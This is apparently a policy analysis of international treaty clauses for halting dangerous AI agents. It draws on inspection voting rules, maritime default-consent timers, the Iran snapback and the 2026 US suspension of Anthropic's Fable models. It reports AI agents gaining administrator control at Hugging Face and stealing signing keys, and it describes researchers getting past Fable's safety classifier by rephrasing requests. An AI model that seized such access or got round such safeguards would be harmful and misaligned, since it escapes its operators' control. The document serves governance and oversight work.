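The voting rule also determines how many supporters each side needs. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead if 11 of the council's 41 members decline to vote against it. If the requesting and inspected states both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote and nine are enough. On the test-ban council, 22 members can block an inspection by not attending. A quorum can have the same effect. In *If Anyone Builds It*, the council needs ten of its 15 members for a valid meeting, so six absentees can prevent any decision.

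Inspection rules are a limited model for suspension clauses because a suspension is more disruptive than an inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the factory loses some time. A mistaken suspension halts a business and perhaps a public service that relied on it. A host state could sensibly accept the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for inspectors in its data centres but refuse the same rule for an order to turn them off.

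The need for speed is an argument against waiting for the council to decide. In July, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level control at Hugging Face. If a request had been filed when the attack began on 11 July, a council that used its full 96 hours would have decided on 15 July, two days after the attack ended. Even a 12-hour wait would have used up most of the time before the agents gained control. The chemical procedure avoids this delay because preparations continue while the council deliberates. The equivalent for AI would be an immediate halt that the council may cancel.

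### A strong right that no state has used

Nobody has yet used either procedure to investigate a real suspicion. The convention entered into force in 1997, and OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no party had requested a challenge inspection.

States have had occasion to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a gas cylinder dropped from a Syrian government helicopter killed 43 people in Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later. Greengarden asks why Washington struck Syria when it could have requested an inspection.

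States have mostly used gentler methods. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain under other arrangements. Parties can also ask the council to obtain an explanation from another state. France and other states jointly submitted such a request on 5 March 2026. France sent the council another note about it on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

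It is unclear why states avoid the stronger step. Galvis (2025) observes in *For the Sake of All Mankind* that people often see the challenge inspection as the most aggressive form of investigation, and a government that accuses a rival and finds nothing would look foolish. A less discouraging explanation is that the threat of an inspection deters cheating, so nobody needs to carry one out. The absence of requests fits both explanations, but it does show that a generous voting rule will not make states use a procedure. If A were too embarrassed to invoke an AI clause, the hospitals would stay locked.

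If a state did ask, practical gaps could slow the inspectors. As of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 parties had not told the OPCW where a team should enter the country, 107 had no usable radio frequencies on record, and 20 had given incomplete visa information or none. The convention requires states to provide all of these details, and doing so takes little more than filling in forms. For AI, the corresponding details would be the name of the office that receives a request, the keys that authenticate it and the domestic law that lets the office act. An agency should test these by sending practice requests, because it might otherwise learn during an attack that a telephone number no longer works.

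The test-ban procedure has never been used, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 listed states must ratify it first, and The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States* reports that nine countries are still holding out. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 completed the Pacific region but did not change that number. Each listed state can, in effect, veto the treaty's entry into force. An AI clause that required ratification by every country with large data centres could be held up in the same way.

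The treaty's preparatory organisation has been rehearsing inspections in the meantime. It scheduled an exercise in Namibia for 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026), which the CTBTO (2026) describes as the first since 2014. Twelve years is a long gap for nuclear inspectors, and data-centre technology would change greatly in that time.

### The veto at the Security Council

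The Security Council must approve a measure before it can go ahead. Approval requires nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, but it does not count toward the nine votes either.

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement. This duty does not cover binding enforcement measures, which are the kind A needs. If B or C is a permanent member, it can therefore veto an order against its own company.

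When a veto has blocked a decision, states have sometimes moved it to another body. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW body that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The following June, the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible. Russia did not accept the result. In 2025, its representative told the Security Council that he had serious doubts about the secretariat's record and called the preparation of the report on Douma a "direct forgery", according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Other council members praised the organisation's work. Russia could no longer block a finding, but it could still reject one. That may be tolerable for a report on a past attack, but it is a greater problem for an AI suspension, because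 the state that rejects the finding may be the one hosting the machines.

Another way around the veto is to require a vote to prevent a measure rather than to impose it. In 2015 the Security Council endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran and lifted its sanctions on the country, on the condition that they would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

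Suppose an AI treaty worked the same way, with a halt that continued until the council voted to end it. The host state, B, could not veto the halt even if it were a permanent member. But if the requesting state, A, were a permanent member, it could veto the halt's removal indefinitely, even after everyone else had concluded that the evidence was wrong. This design transfers the veto from the host to the requesting state, so it should come with an expiry date.

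### When the host is also the developer state

In the running example, B and C are different countries. B earns rent and taxes from the data centre, but the company's profits and prestige belong to C. Often the data centre and the company will be in the same country. Its government may want the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and its armed forces may use the same model. That country can learn the facts most easily, because it has the logs, the engineers and the police powers, but it also has the strongest reason to play them down.

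Having the machines in state B and the company in state C helps only a little. B will find it easier to order the halt, but it may know only the agent's network addresses. The company in C has the records that explain what the agent was doing. If C sits on the council, it can vote to protect the company unless the treaty prevents it.

The inspection treaties address conflicts of interest mainly by limiting who may vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the requesting and inspected states from the vote on stopping an inspection. The test-ban treaty lets both states speak in the council but not vote. Neither treaty excludes the home state of a company involved in the case, because that conflict doesn't usually arise with a suspected factory or test site. An AI clause should also exclude the developer's home state from voting.

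Excluding the developer's home state from the vote works badly in a small council. The version that Scher and colleagues propose begins with the United States and China, so if the developer is American or Chinese, the other superpower would be the only voter. A council of 41 members would still have at least 38 voters.

Allies and states with poor records of their own are harder to exclude. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) opposed Russia's candidacy for the OPCW's council on the ground that a state that breaches the convention should not decide how others implement it. The principle is reasonable, but someone has to establish the breach first, and the accused state will usually dispute it. Excluding A, B and C by their roles in the case is cruder but can be done in minutes.

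The treaty can also separate finding the facts from judging them by requiring the host state to send the relevant logs to the secretariat when it makes its argument to the council. A host that was also the developer state could still argue that the halt was unnecessary, but other governments would be looking at the same records.

### The case for national control and the case for an agency

The strongest argument for leaving the decision with states is that only they can carry it out. B's minister, unlike an official in another country, can send police to a data centre in B and must answer to B's courts and voters for a mistake. National control also avoids creating a single office that can halt computers in dozens of countries, which intelligence services and criminal gangs would try to penetrate. B may also be more willing to ratify a treaty that lets it refuse, and the clause has no force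 in B without ratification.

This argument is convincing for ordinary cases. B does not want to host an agent that attacks hospitals, and its officials will probably be glad to stop one run by an obscure firm. Most requests might never need an international decision.

An international agency becomes useful when the host state has something to lose by agreeing to a suspension. It gives the smaller of two states a hearing that doesn't depend on how much the larger one values good relations with it. It can also compare requests from many countries and notice, for example, that the requesting state's last six were unfounded. An agency can help even when the host government is willing to act. A minister who shuts down the country's most admired company on a foreign neighbour's word will face harsh criticism in parliament, and the decision is easier to defend if an independent agency examined the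 evidence and the treaty required the shutdown.

The agency needs some protection against states that use it to harass their competitors. If a state files a frivolous or abusive request, the test-ban treaty lets its council make that state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The chemical convention only has its council consider whether the offender should bear some of the inspection's cost. Losing the right to request would probably deter A more than a bill would, because A might need the clause for a real emergency the following year.

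If the host state resists a halt, the case for letting an international agency decide seems stronger the shorter and narrower the halt is. A government might let foreign officials block one customer's account for three days, but none is likely to let them close its largest data centre indefinitely.

### A fast decision, then a slower one

That difference suggests splitting the decision into two stages. A duty officer in the secretariat could order a narrow halt, and a council of governments would then decide whether to extend or widen it. The test-ban treaty already votes in stages, though its voting rules become more favourable to the inspectors over time. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes. After the team's first report, due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless 26 of the 51 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples, which is more intrusive, needs a separate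 majority in favour.

A suspension should probably become harder to continue over time, because its cost to the operator grows every day and the evidence ought to improve. MIRI's emergency rule changes work this way. One official can make them immediately, but they lapse unless a council approves them. The duty officer's halt could likewise take effect unless it is voted down (a red-light rule), then need a vote of approval to last longer (a green-light vote).

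In the council of 41, 20 members again favour the halt, 10 oppose it and 11 are silent. At 2 a.m., the officer orders B to block the agent's account for 72 hours. The council has 12 hours to cancel the order, which takes 31 votes. Only 10 members object, so the halt stands. Extending it requires 25 votes before the 72 hours end. If nobody has changed sides, A has only 20 votes and the account reopens when the order expires.

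A then has three days to persuade five of the 11 silent governments. If B's logs show that the agent broke into the hospitals, A should be able to do so. If they show that a person used stolen credentials, A will also lose some of its 20 supporters. By the end of the three days, the hospitals will have had that time to repair their systems undisturbed.

This arrangement is acceptable only if the officer's power stays small, so turning off a whole data centre should require a political decision. The treaty should also forbid a second interim order on the same facts, because an ambitious officer could otherwise renew the same halt every three days under a new case number. The council can still decide badly if members vote for their allies.

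A suspension clause could also copy the test-ban treaty's rule for ending inspections. If the inspectors recommend ending an inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of the council, 34 members, vote within 72 hours to continue. Technical staff who found that A had identified the wrong machine could end a suspension in the same way, and A's allies would need a two-thirds majority to keep it going.

The officer's order would still reach the operator through B's own government, so B's law would have to require the receiving office to forward any valid order without reconsidering it. If a minister had to approve each order, B would keep its veto in practice.

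## Timers that turn silence into consent

B's receiving office can defeat even that rule by doing nothing. The official on duty may be asleep, or a minister may find a missed message less embarrassing than a public decision. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unread in an Australian government inbox for about 36 hours. With a default-consent timer, a host state gains nothing from that kind of delay.

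The AI treaty drafts have no timer that treats a state's silence as consent to a suspension. The closest working models are maritime agreements, in which some states have agreed that a foreign crew may board a ship if the ship's home state doesn't answer a request in time.

### From the request to the halt

Suppose a treaty gives B four hours. The procedure on the night of the hospital attack would go like this:

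1. At 2 a.m., A sends an authenticated request, meaning one that B can verify came from A. It identifies the machines, summarises the evidence and specifies the halt A wants.
2. B's office acknowledges receipt. A computer can do this in seconds.
3. The clock starts, and both sides record that it will run out at 6 a.m.
4. B may agree, refuse, ask for more information or halt the agent itself.
5. If B has not replied by 6 a.m., the treaty treats it as having agreed.
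6. The operator carries out the halt.

The clause should carefully define when the clock starts. If it starts when B acknowledges the request, B can keep it from starting by not replying. If it starts when A sends the request, B's four hours may run out without the message ever arriving. Starting the clock with an automatic receipt from B's own server mostly avoids these problems, since no official has to decide whether to send it.

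The last step is harder on land than at sea, where a navy's boarding party is already next to the ship when the waiting time runs out. A has nobody in B's data centre, and the operator there should obey only B's government. B's law could solve this by having the receiving office's system forward the order to the operator at 6 a.m. unless an official stops it, which would apply a red-light rule inside B's own administration.

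### Two-hour and four-hour clocks at sea

In December 2002, a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, a freighter registered in Cambodia, and found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought them. Two days after the interception, the United States let the ship continue, saying that there was authority to stop and search it but no clear authority to seize the missiles. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005) describes the incident as an important impetus for the initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003. Its participants cooperate to intercept weapons of mass destruction and related goods in transit.

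To board another ship in international waters, a warship usually needs permission from the state whose flag that ship flies, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States therefore negotiated boarding agreements with states that register large merchant fleets.

Panama had already accepted a deadline for answering U.S. requests about ships suspected of carrying drugs. Under the *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* (Bureau of Nonproliferation, 2002), it has two hours to verify that a ship is Panamanian once it receives a request. If it does not respond, the American crew may board and search the ship, inspect its documents and question the people on board. An amendment, the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004), extended the arrangement to weapons of mass destruction and allowed Panama to offer the same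 rights to other countries.

Liberia's 2004 agreement on weapons also treats two hours without an answer as consent, according to the Arms Control Association. A Liberian agreement on drugs from the same year, *Cooperation to Suppress Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs*, counts the two hours from when the other side acknowledges the request. The Marshall Islands negotiated four hours, also counted from acknowledgement, in the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (U.S. Department of State, 2004). Both texts require an immediate acknowledgement, but if none comes, the period never begins.

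The *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (Bureau of Nonproliferation, 2005) is more cautious. If Belize has not replied two hours after acknowledging a request, the United States only has to contact it again and find out why. If nobody can be reached, an American crew may board to check the ship's nationality from its documents. The agreement treats Belize as having authorised a search only if the ship turns out to be Belizean. Belize may also ask for more information or time.

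A treaty can set a deadline for a reply without specifying what happens if none comes. The *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (U.S. Department of State, 2008) requires the Bahamas to confirm or deny a ship's nationality within two hours of the request, but specifies no consequence if it does not answer. The agreement was still not in force in early 2011.

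In August 2004, American officials estimated that boarding procedures of this general kind covered more than half of the world's commercial shipping (U.S. Department of State, *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement*, 2004). That estimate includes agreements with other partners, so it does not show how much shipping was subject to a default-consent timer.

The multilateral version is weaker because silence counts as consent only for states that opt in. The *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005, text reproduced by the Centre for International Law) adds to a 1988 treaty against attacks on shipping. Article 8bis ordinarily forbids boarding a ship without the flag state's express authorisation. But a state may notify the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, that other parties may board and search its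 ships if it has not responded within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm nationality. It may also give standing permission, with no waiting period.

It is unclear how many states have accepted the four-hour rule. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* lists nine parties with reservations or declarations, including the United States, France and Germany, but a declaration can concern something else, so not all nine have necessarily accepted the rule.

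| Agreement | Clock | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Panama, drugs and later weapons | 2 hours from receipt | The other party may board and search |
| Liberia, weapons | 2 hours without an answer | Counts as consent |
| Liberia, drugs | 2 hours from acknowledgement | The other party may board and search |
| Marshall Islands | 4 hours from acknowledgement | The other party may board and search |
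| Belize | 2 hours from acknowledgement | The other party must ask why; if it cannot make contact, it may check documents and then search a Belizean ship |
| Bahamas | 2 hours from the request | None stated |
| SUA Protocol, ordinary rule | None | No boarding |
| SUA Protocol, optional rule | 4 hours from acknowledgement | Other parties may board and search |

These short deadlines are realistic partly because the first question is easy to answer. A shipping registry can look up whether a vessel is on its books. Representatives of Liberia's registry helped draft its agreement, according to the trade site MarineLink. A data-centre company can also look up who rents the machine at a given address. Deciding whether to halt that customer's agent takes more judgement, so an AI clause could set one deadline for identifying the machine and preserving its logs, and a longer one for the halt.

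A state can withdraw its acceptance of the SUA four-hour rule at any time. If an AI treaty copied that, B could receive A's request at 2 a.m. and withdraw its advance consent at 5 a.m., an hour before the time ran out. Panama's arrangement requires six months' notice of termination, and Belize's requires a year. A rule that withdrawal doesn't affect pending requests would prevent such a last-minute withdrawal from blocking A's request, even with a much shorter notice period.

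### What silence permits

The texts that specify what silence authorises limit it to boarding and searching the ship. Under the U.S. Department of State's agreement with the Marshall Islands, a boarding crew that finds evidence of weapons trafficking must still ask for authority to detain the ship and wait for instructions. The SUA Protocol similarly requires the flag state's express authorisation for any additional measures, except those needed to relieve imminent danger to people's lives or those that another agreement allows.

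A search interrupts the voyage, so it resembles a short halt during which the operator checks its logs. Keeping an agent offline for a week is closer to detaining the ship. The maritime agreements therefore give some support to a rule under which B's silence allows a halt of a day or two, but little to an indefinite suspension. The exception for danger to life could help the hospitals, because a clause could allow a short halt to continue without a reply from B for as long as patients were at risk.

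The comparison is also limited because these timers apply to ships outside any state's territorial waters. B's data centre is on B's own territory, where its right to exclude foreign officials is strongest, so B would concede much more by accepting the same timer there.

Denmark added a further qualification when it ratified the SUA Protocol in 2018. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, an authorisation from Denmark means only that it will not complain about an infringement of its sovereignty. Danish authorities cannot authorise another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. If B took the same view, its silence might protect A from a claim after a remote shutdown, but a company in B would not have to obey A without an order under B's own law.

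A state may accept a timer in one setting and reject it in another. Belize agreed to the cautious version of the timer in its weapons agreement with the United States. But in a declaration on a Caribbean agreement against drug trafficking, recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database, it insisted that other parties obtain express written consent before boarding its ships.

### Forged requests

A default-consent timer makes forgery more attractive because an impostor no longer needs anyone to approve the request. A convincing forgery that reaches the right office when few staff are working may be enough to take a competitor's system offline.

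The *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) has the most detailed safeguards of these texts. Requests should be in writing, and the parties use model forms for their communications. A request must include "sufficiently reliable information" to support the suspicion. In urgent cases the United States may ask orally, but only to the Cypriot foreign minister, the ministry's permanent secretary or the Cypriot ambassador to the United States. It must then confirm the request in writing straight away.

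These rules get the request to somebody with authority, but they are less good at establishing who is calling. A familiar voice on the telephone is poor evidence now that software can imitate it. An AI clause should require a digital signature, a code that A calculates from the message with a secret key. B checks the code with a matching public key that A registered in advance. If anyone changes the request, the check fails.

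A signature does not stop an attacker from resending an old request, so each request also needs a serial number and an expiry time. A signature also doesn't help if the attacker obtains the key, as some of OpenAI's agents did with the company's signing keys in July. States should therefore keep their keys on devices with no network connection, require signatures from two separate offices, and have a quick way to cancel a stolen key. For any halt that affects more than one customer, B's duty officer could call A back on a number already on file, never one given in the message.

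Even perfect authentication proves only that A sent the request. The timer gives B time to check whether A's evidence is sound.

### Severed communications

B may be silent because it cannot reply. A storm may have taken down its network, or the agent attacking A may also have disabled B's ministry, in which case B might badly want the halt.

A deliberate cut to the line is more worrying, because an attacker who can send a forged request and then block B's refusal can make B's apparent silence count as consent. Stopping the clock whenever the line fails could prevent this, but it would also let a reluctant B stop the clock by unplugging its own equipment.

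Belize's agreement is a better model because silence leads to an attempt to find out what has happened and then to a limited step. An AI treaty might similarly require A to try two independent channels, such as B's embassy and the treaty's secretariat, and to log each attempt. If both failed, A should get only the narrowest useful halt, perhaps a 24-hour block on one account, and not the power to close a data centre. B could cancel the halt as soon as communications returned.

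Regular tests would reduce the problem. The boarding agreements already require contact points that can receive, process and respond to requests at any time. A treaty office could send a signed test message every hour, so that both governments would learn of a failure to respond before they needed the line.

### Refusal by reflex

The maritime texts all let the flag state refuse without giving reasons. A timer modelled on them would help A if the host is absent or disorganised, but not if the host refuses.

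A timer could even make refusals more common. At 5:45 a.m., B's duty officer might have incomplete logs and fifteen minutes left to respond. If the officer lets the deadline pass and the alarm is false, a company loses business and the officer has to explain why. Refusing looks safer, because the harm from a real attack falls on people in another country. B could also program its server to refuse every request on arrival, which would satisfy the wording of most of these agreements but defeat their purpose.

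A refusal therefore needs to place some burden on B, but not so much that B cannot protect itself. The clause could recognise a refusal only if a named official signed it, gave a reason and attached the operator's relevant logs. The dispute would then pass to the international decision-maker with the evidence already collected. Publishing each state's refusals, and the share that later proved justified, would add some pressure.

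The other replies can cause delay too. Under the Marshall Islands agreement, consent is assumed only if there is "no response", so a message that officials are looking into the matter could prevent that. Belize's agreement sets no limit on how much extra time Belize may request. An AI clause could allow B one two-hour extension, provided that B specified what information was missing.

B might also promise that its own officials will halt the agent. That is the best answer A could receive, since they know the site and can give the operator a valid order. But the boarding agreements set no deadline for officers to arrive when a flag state chooses to send its own. An AI clause should require B to confirm within an hour or so that the agent has stopped. If B doesn't, the original clock should resume.

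### The thirty-day clock on Iran

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under the "snapback" clock in Security Council Resolution 2231. The clock depended on the council's inaction, so Iran could not have stopped the sanctions by replying to a message.

Any state in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement could start the 30 days by notifying the UN Security Council of another participant's significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return unless the council voted to keep them lifted.

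Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed without a veto because it received only four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count. The sanctions returned when the 30 days ended, on the night of 27 September, New York time.

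Iran, Russia and China called the whole procedure invalid. They argued that the three European governments had not properly completed the nuclear agreement's own dispute process and had broken their commitments under the agreement. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute process in January 2020 and that Iran had far exceeded the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment.

A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to start the same clock. It had left the nuclear agreement two years earlier but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's fifteen members disagreed, and its president took no action on the notice.

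In both disputes, the parties disagreed about who could start the clock and what had to happen beforehand, but not about how to count the time. An AI clause should therefore list the offices entitled to make a request and let a neutral official certify within minutes that the form is complete. That certificate would make it harder for B to claim afterwards that no valid request had existed, though it would not settle whether A's evidence was sound.

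Certification would not ensure enforcement. States that rejected the snapback could decline to apply the restored sanctions, and a host that rejected an AI timer could tell its data centre to keep running.

The 30-day Iranian clock gave diplomats time to bargain. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, dealt with their concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. An AI timer lasting a few hours leaves no room for such bargaining, but 30 days would be far too long for the hospitals.

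### How long the timer should run

A longer timer gives B more chance to discover a false alarm, but it also prolongs a real attack. The following model is only illustrative, with invented numbers, but it shows how the two effects can be compared. It uses five quantities:

- *q* is the share of requests that are false alarms.
- *W* is the cost of a wrongful suspension.
- *k* is the hourly rate at which B detects false alarms.
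- *h* is the harm that a real emergency causes each hour.
- *T* is the length of the timer in hours.

The expected cost of one request is:

Cost = *qW* · e^(−*kT*) + (1 − *q*)*hT*

The first term is the harm from false alarms that B fails to catch in time. The factor e^(−*kT*) is the share of false alarms B has not detected when the timer expires, which shrinks as *T* grows. The second term is the harm from real emergencies during the wait.

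The best timer is the one at which a little more waiting would cost as much as it saves. Waiting saves *kqW* · e^(−*kT*) per hour and costs (1 − *q*)*h* per hour. Setting these equal and solving for *T* gives:

Best *T* = (1/*k*) · ln[*qWk* / ((1 − *q*)*h*)]

ln is the natural logarithm. If the fraction inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best timer is zero, because even the first minute of waiting does at least as much harm as it prevents.

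Suppose half of all requests are false alarms, a wrongful suspension causes a loss of 40 units, and *k* is 0.5, which means B takes two hours on average to recognise a false alarm.

| Hourly harm of a real emergency | Best timer | Cost with the best timer | Cost with no wait | Cost with a 4-hour timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 4.6 hours | 6.6 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 10 units | 1.4 hours | 16.9 | 20 | 22.7 |
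| 20 units | 0 | 20 | 20 | 42.7 |

A single time limit for every kind of emergency is likely to be a mistake. The Marshall Islands' four-hour limit would be almost ideal when harm is slow, but if harm accrued at 10 units an hour, it would be worse than halting the agent immediately.

The best timer length depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. In the earlier cyber agency example, about 84% of alerts that passed one test were false, compared with about 22% of those that passed two. With an hourly harm of 10 units and the other values unchanged, the best timer is 4.7 hours for an alert that passed one test and zero for an alert that passed two. A could therefore get a shorter timer by sending better evidence.

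The best timer also depends on how much the halt covers. If wrongly blocking a single account would do only 4 units of harm, B would need no waiting time even in the slowest of the three emergencies. If the request covered a whole data centre and a mistake would do 400 units of harm, the best timer in an emergency doing 10 units of harm an hour would be about six hours.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, the harm is the same every hour, but an agent that has just gained administrator access can do far more damage in its fourth hour than in its first. If harm accelerates, the timer should usually be shorter. The model also assumes that the halt ends the harm at once and that a wrongful suspension causes the same total loss however long it lasts.

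Another assumption is that B stays silent throughout every real emergency. But B might confirm the attack after an hour and agree to the halt. Waiting would then do less harm on average, and B could reasonably have a longer timer. A shorter timer might also raise the share of false alarms, because it would be more tempting to a state that wants to harass a competitor.

Another assumption in the model is that B starts checking as soon as the request arrives. If the duty officer is asleep for the first three hours, those hours only prolong the attack. At 2 units of harm an hour, the best timer is 1.8 hours if B takes half an hour on average to recognise a false alarm, and 6.9 hours if B takes ten. If B takes twenty hours on average, the best timer is zero, because B would get so little checking done during the wait that it might as well halt the agent first and investigate afterwards.

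## Expiry, review and restoration

If B is to halt an agent before investigating, the treaty must also settle how the halt ends. Someone must check the evidence, the order must expire unless someone renews it, and the operator must know what it has to do to switch the system back on. In June 2026, the United States suspended two AI models without any of these rules, though both were back after 19 days.

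### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work.

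On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also rents it computing power. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened next differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that officials had asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours.

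Both models were still online when the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The 90-minute figure therefore comes from a telephone demand that Anthropic did not meet. The halt under the formal order took more than four and a half hours.

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

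It is unclear whether Washington wanted that result. IAPP argues that the order covered foreigners everywhere mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. But thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Both accounts may be right, since an official who wanted the model offline for everybody could have used a rule about foreigners to do it.

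In the letter, officials said they feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received no specific details and only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, gave a much graver account, saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

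Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has read Amazon's report, says the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. By Anthropic's own account, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. Anthropic tried that task on eight other models, some much weaker, and all could do it.

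Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. The government's case is harder to assess. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that the government left no public written record. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The order had not gone through an interagency review, and he said it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

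Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June, a second letter allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

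In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

No court ruled on the order. Legion, a legal-technology company in San Jose that used Fable, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike it down (The Next Web, 2026), but withdrew the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The withdrawal left open whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the idea a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised three times since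 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

Anthropic did get a ruling in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in March. In late August, a judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge was independent and willing to rule against the government on a question of national security. But the ruling came about five months after the designation, and a wrongly suspended company may not be able to wait that long.

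### What a treaty clause would have governed

No foreign government asked the United States to suspend the models. The United States gave an order to one of its own companies, so there was a developer state but no requesting state, and a clause about requests from abroad would not have applied.

The effects still reached other countries. CEPA describes a cut-off that came without warning or a transition period and hurt cyber defenders. According to thezvi, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and Washington refused. A suspension clause would not have helped him. A treaty could separately require a state to warn the others before a domestic order cuts off users in their countries, but that promise would concern trade and supply more than emergencies.

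Suppose instead that Britain had discovered the bypass and asked the United States to suspend Fable. Britain would have had to show in writing that the evidence met the trigger, which would have been difficult when nobody had reported an attack. It would also have had to explain why the request covered Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic protected mainly by choosing who could use it. Any suspension would have had an end date, a hearing and stated conditions for restarting.

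The clause would not have settled whether American export law covers access to a model, and the US government could still have suspended an American model for its own reasons.

### What a restart cannot bring back

Fable came back undamaged because Anthropic had kept the model and only closed access to it, but some of the losses were permanent. TechSpot reports that Legion said every day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. Companies that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost two weeks of their head start over attackers. Alex Stamos, a security specialist quoted by thezvi, said AI customers were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. Customers may keep those contracts long after the original model returns.

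The harm also grows unevenly as a suspension continues. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to sign up new clients. The firm might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

Medical use is the most serious case. Suppose a hospital in B uses the suspended model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If a patient receives the wrong drugs during a two-day halt, restoring the model afterward would not undo the harm. B could reduce this risk by keeping a register of hospitals and other essential users, so that an order can exempt them or give them time to switch to a substitute.

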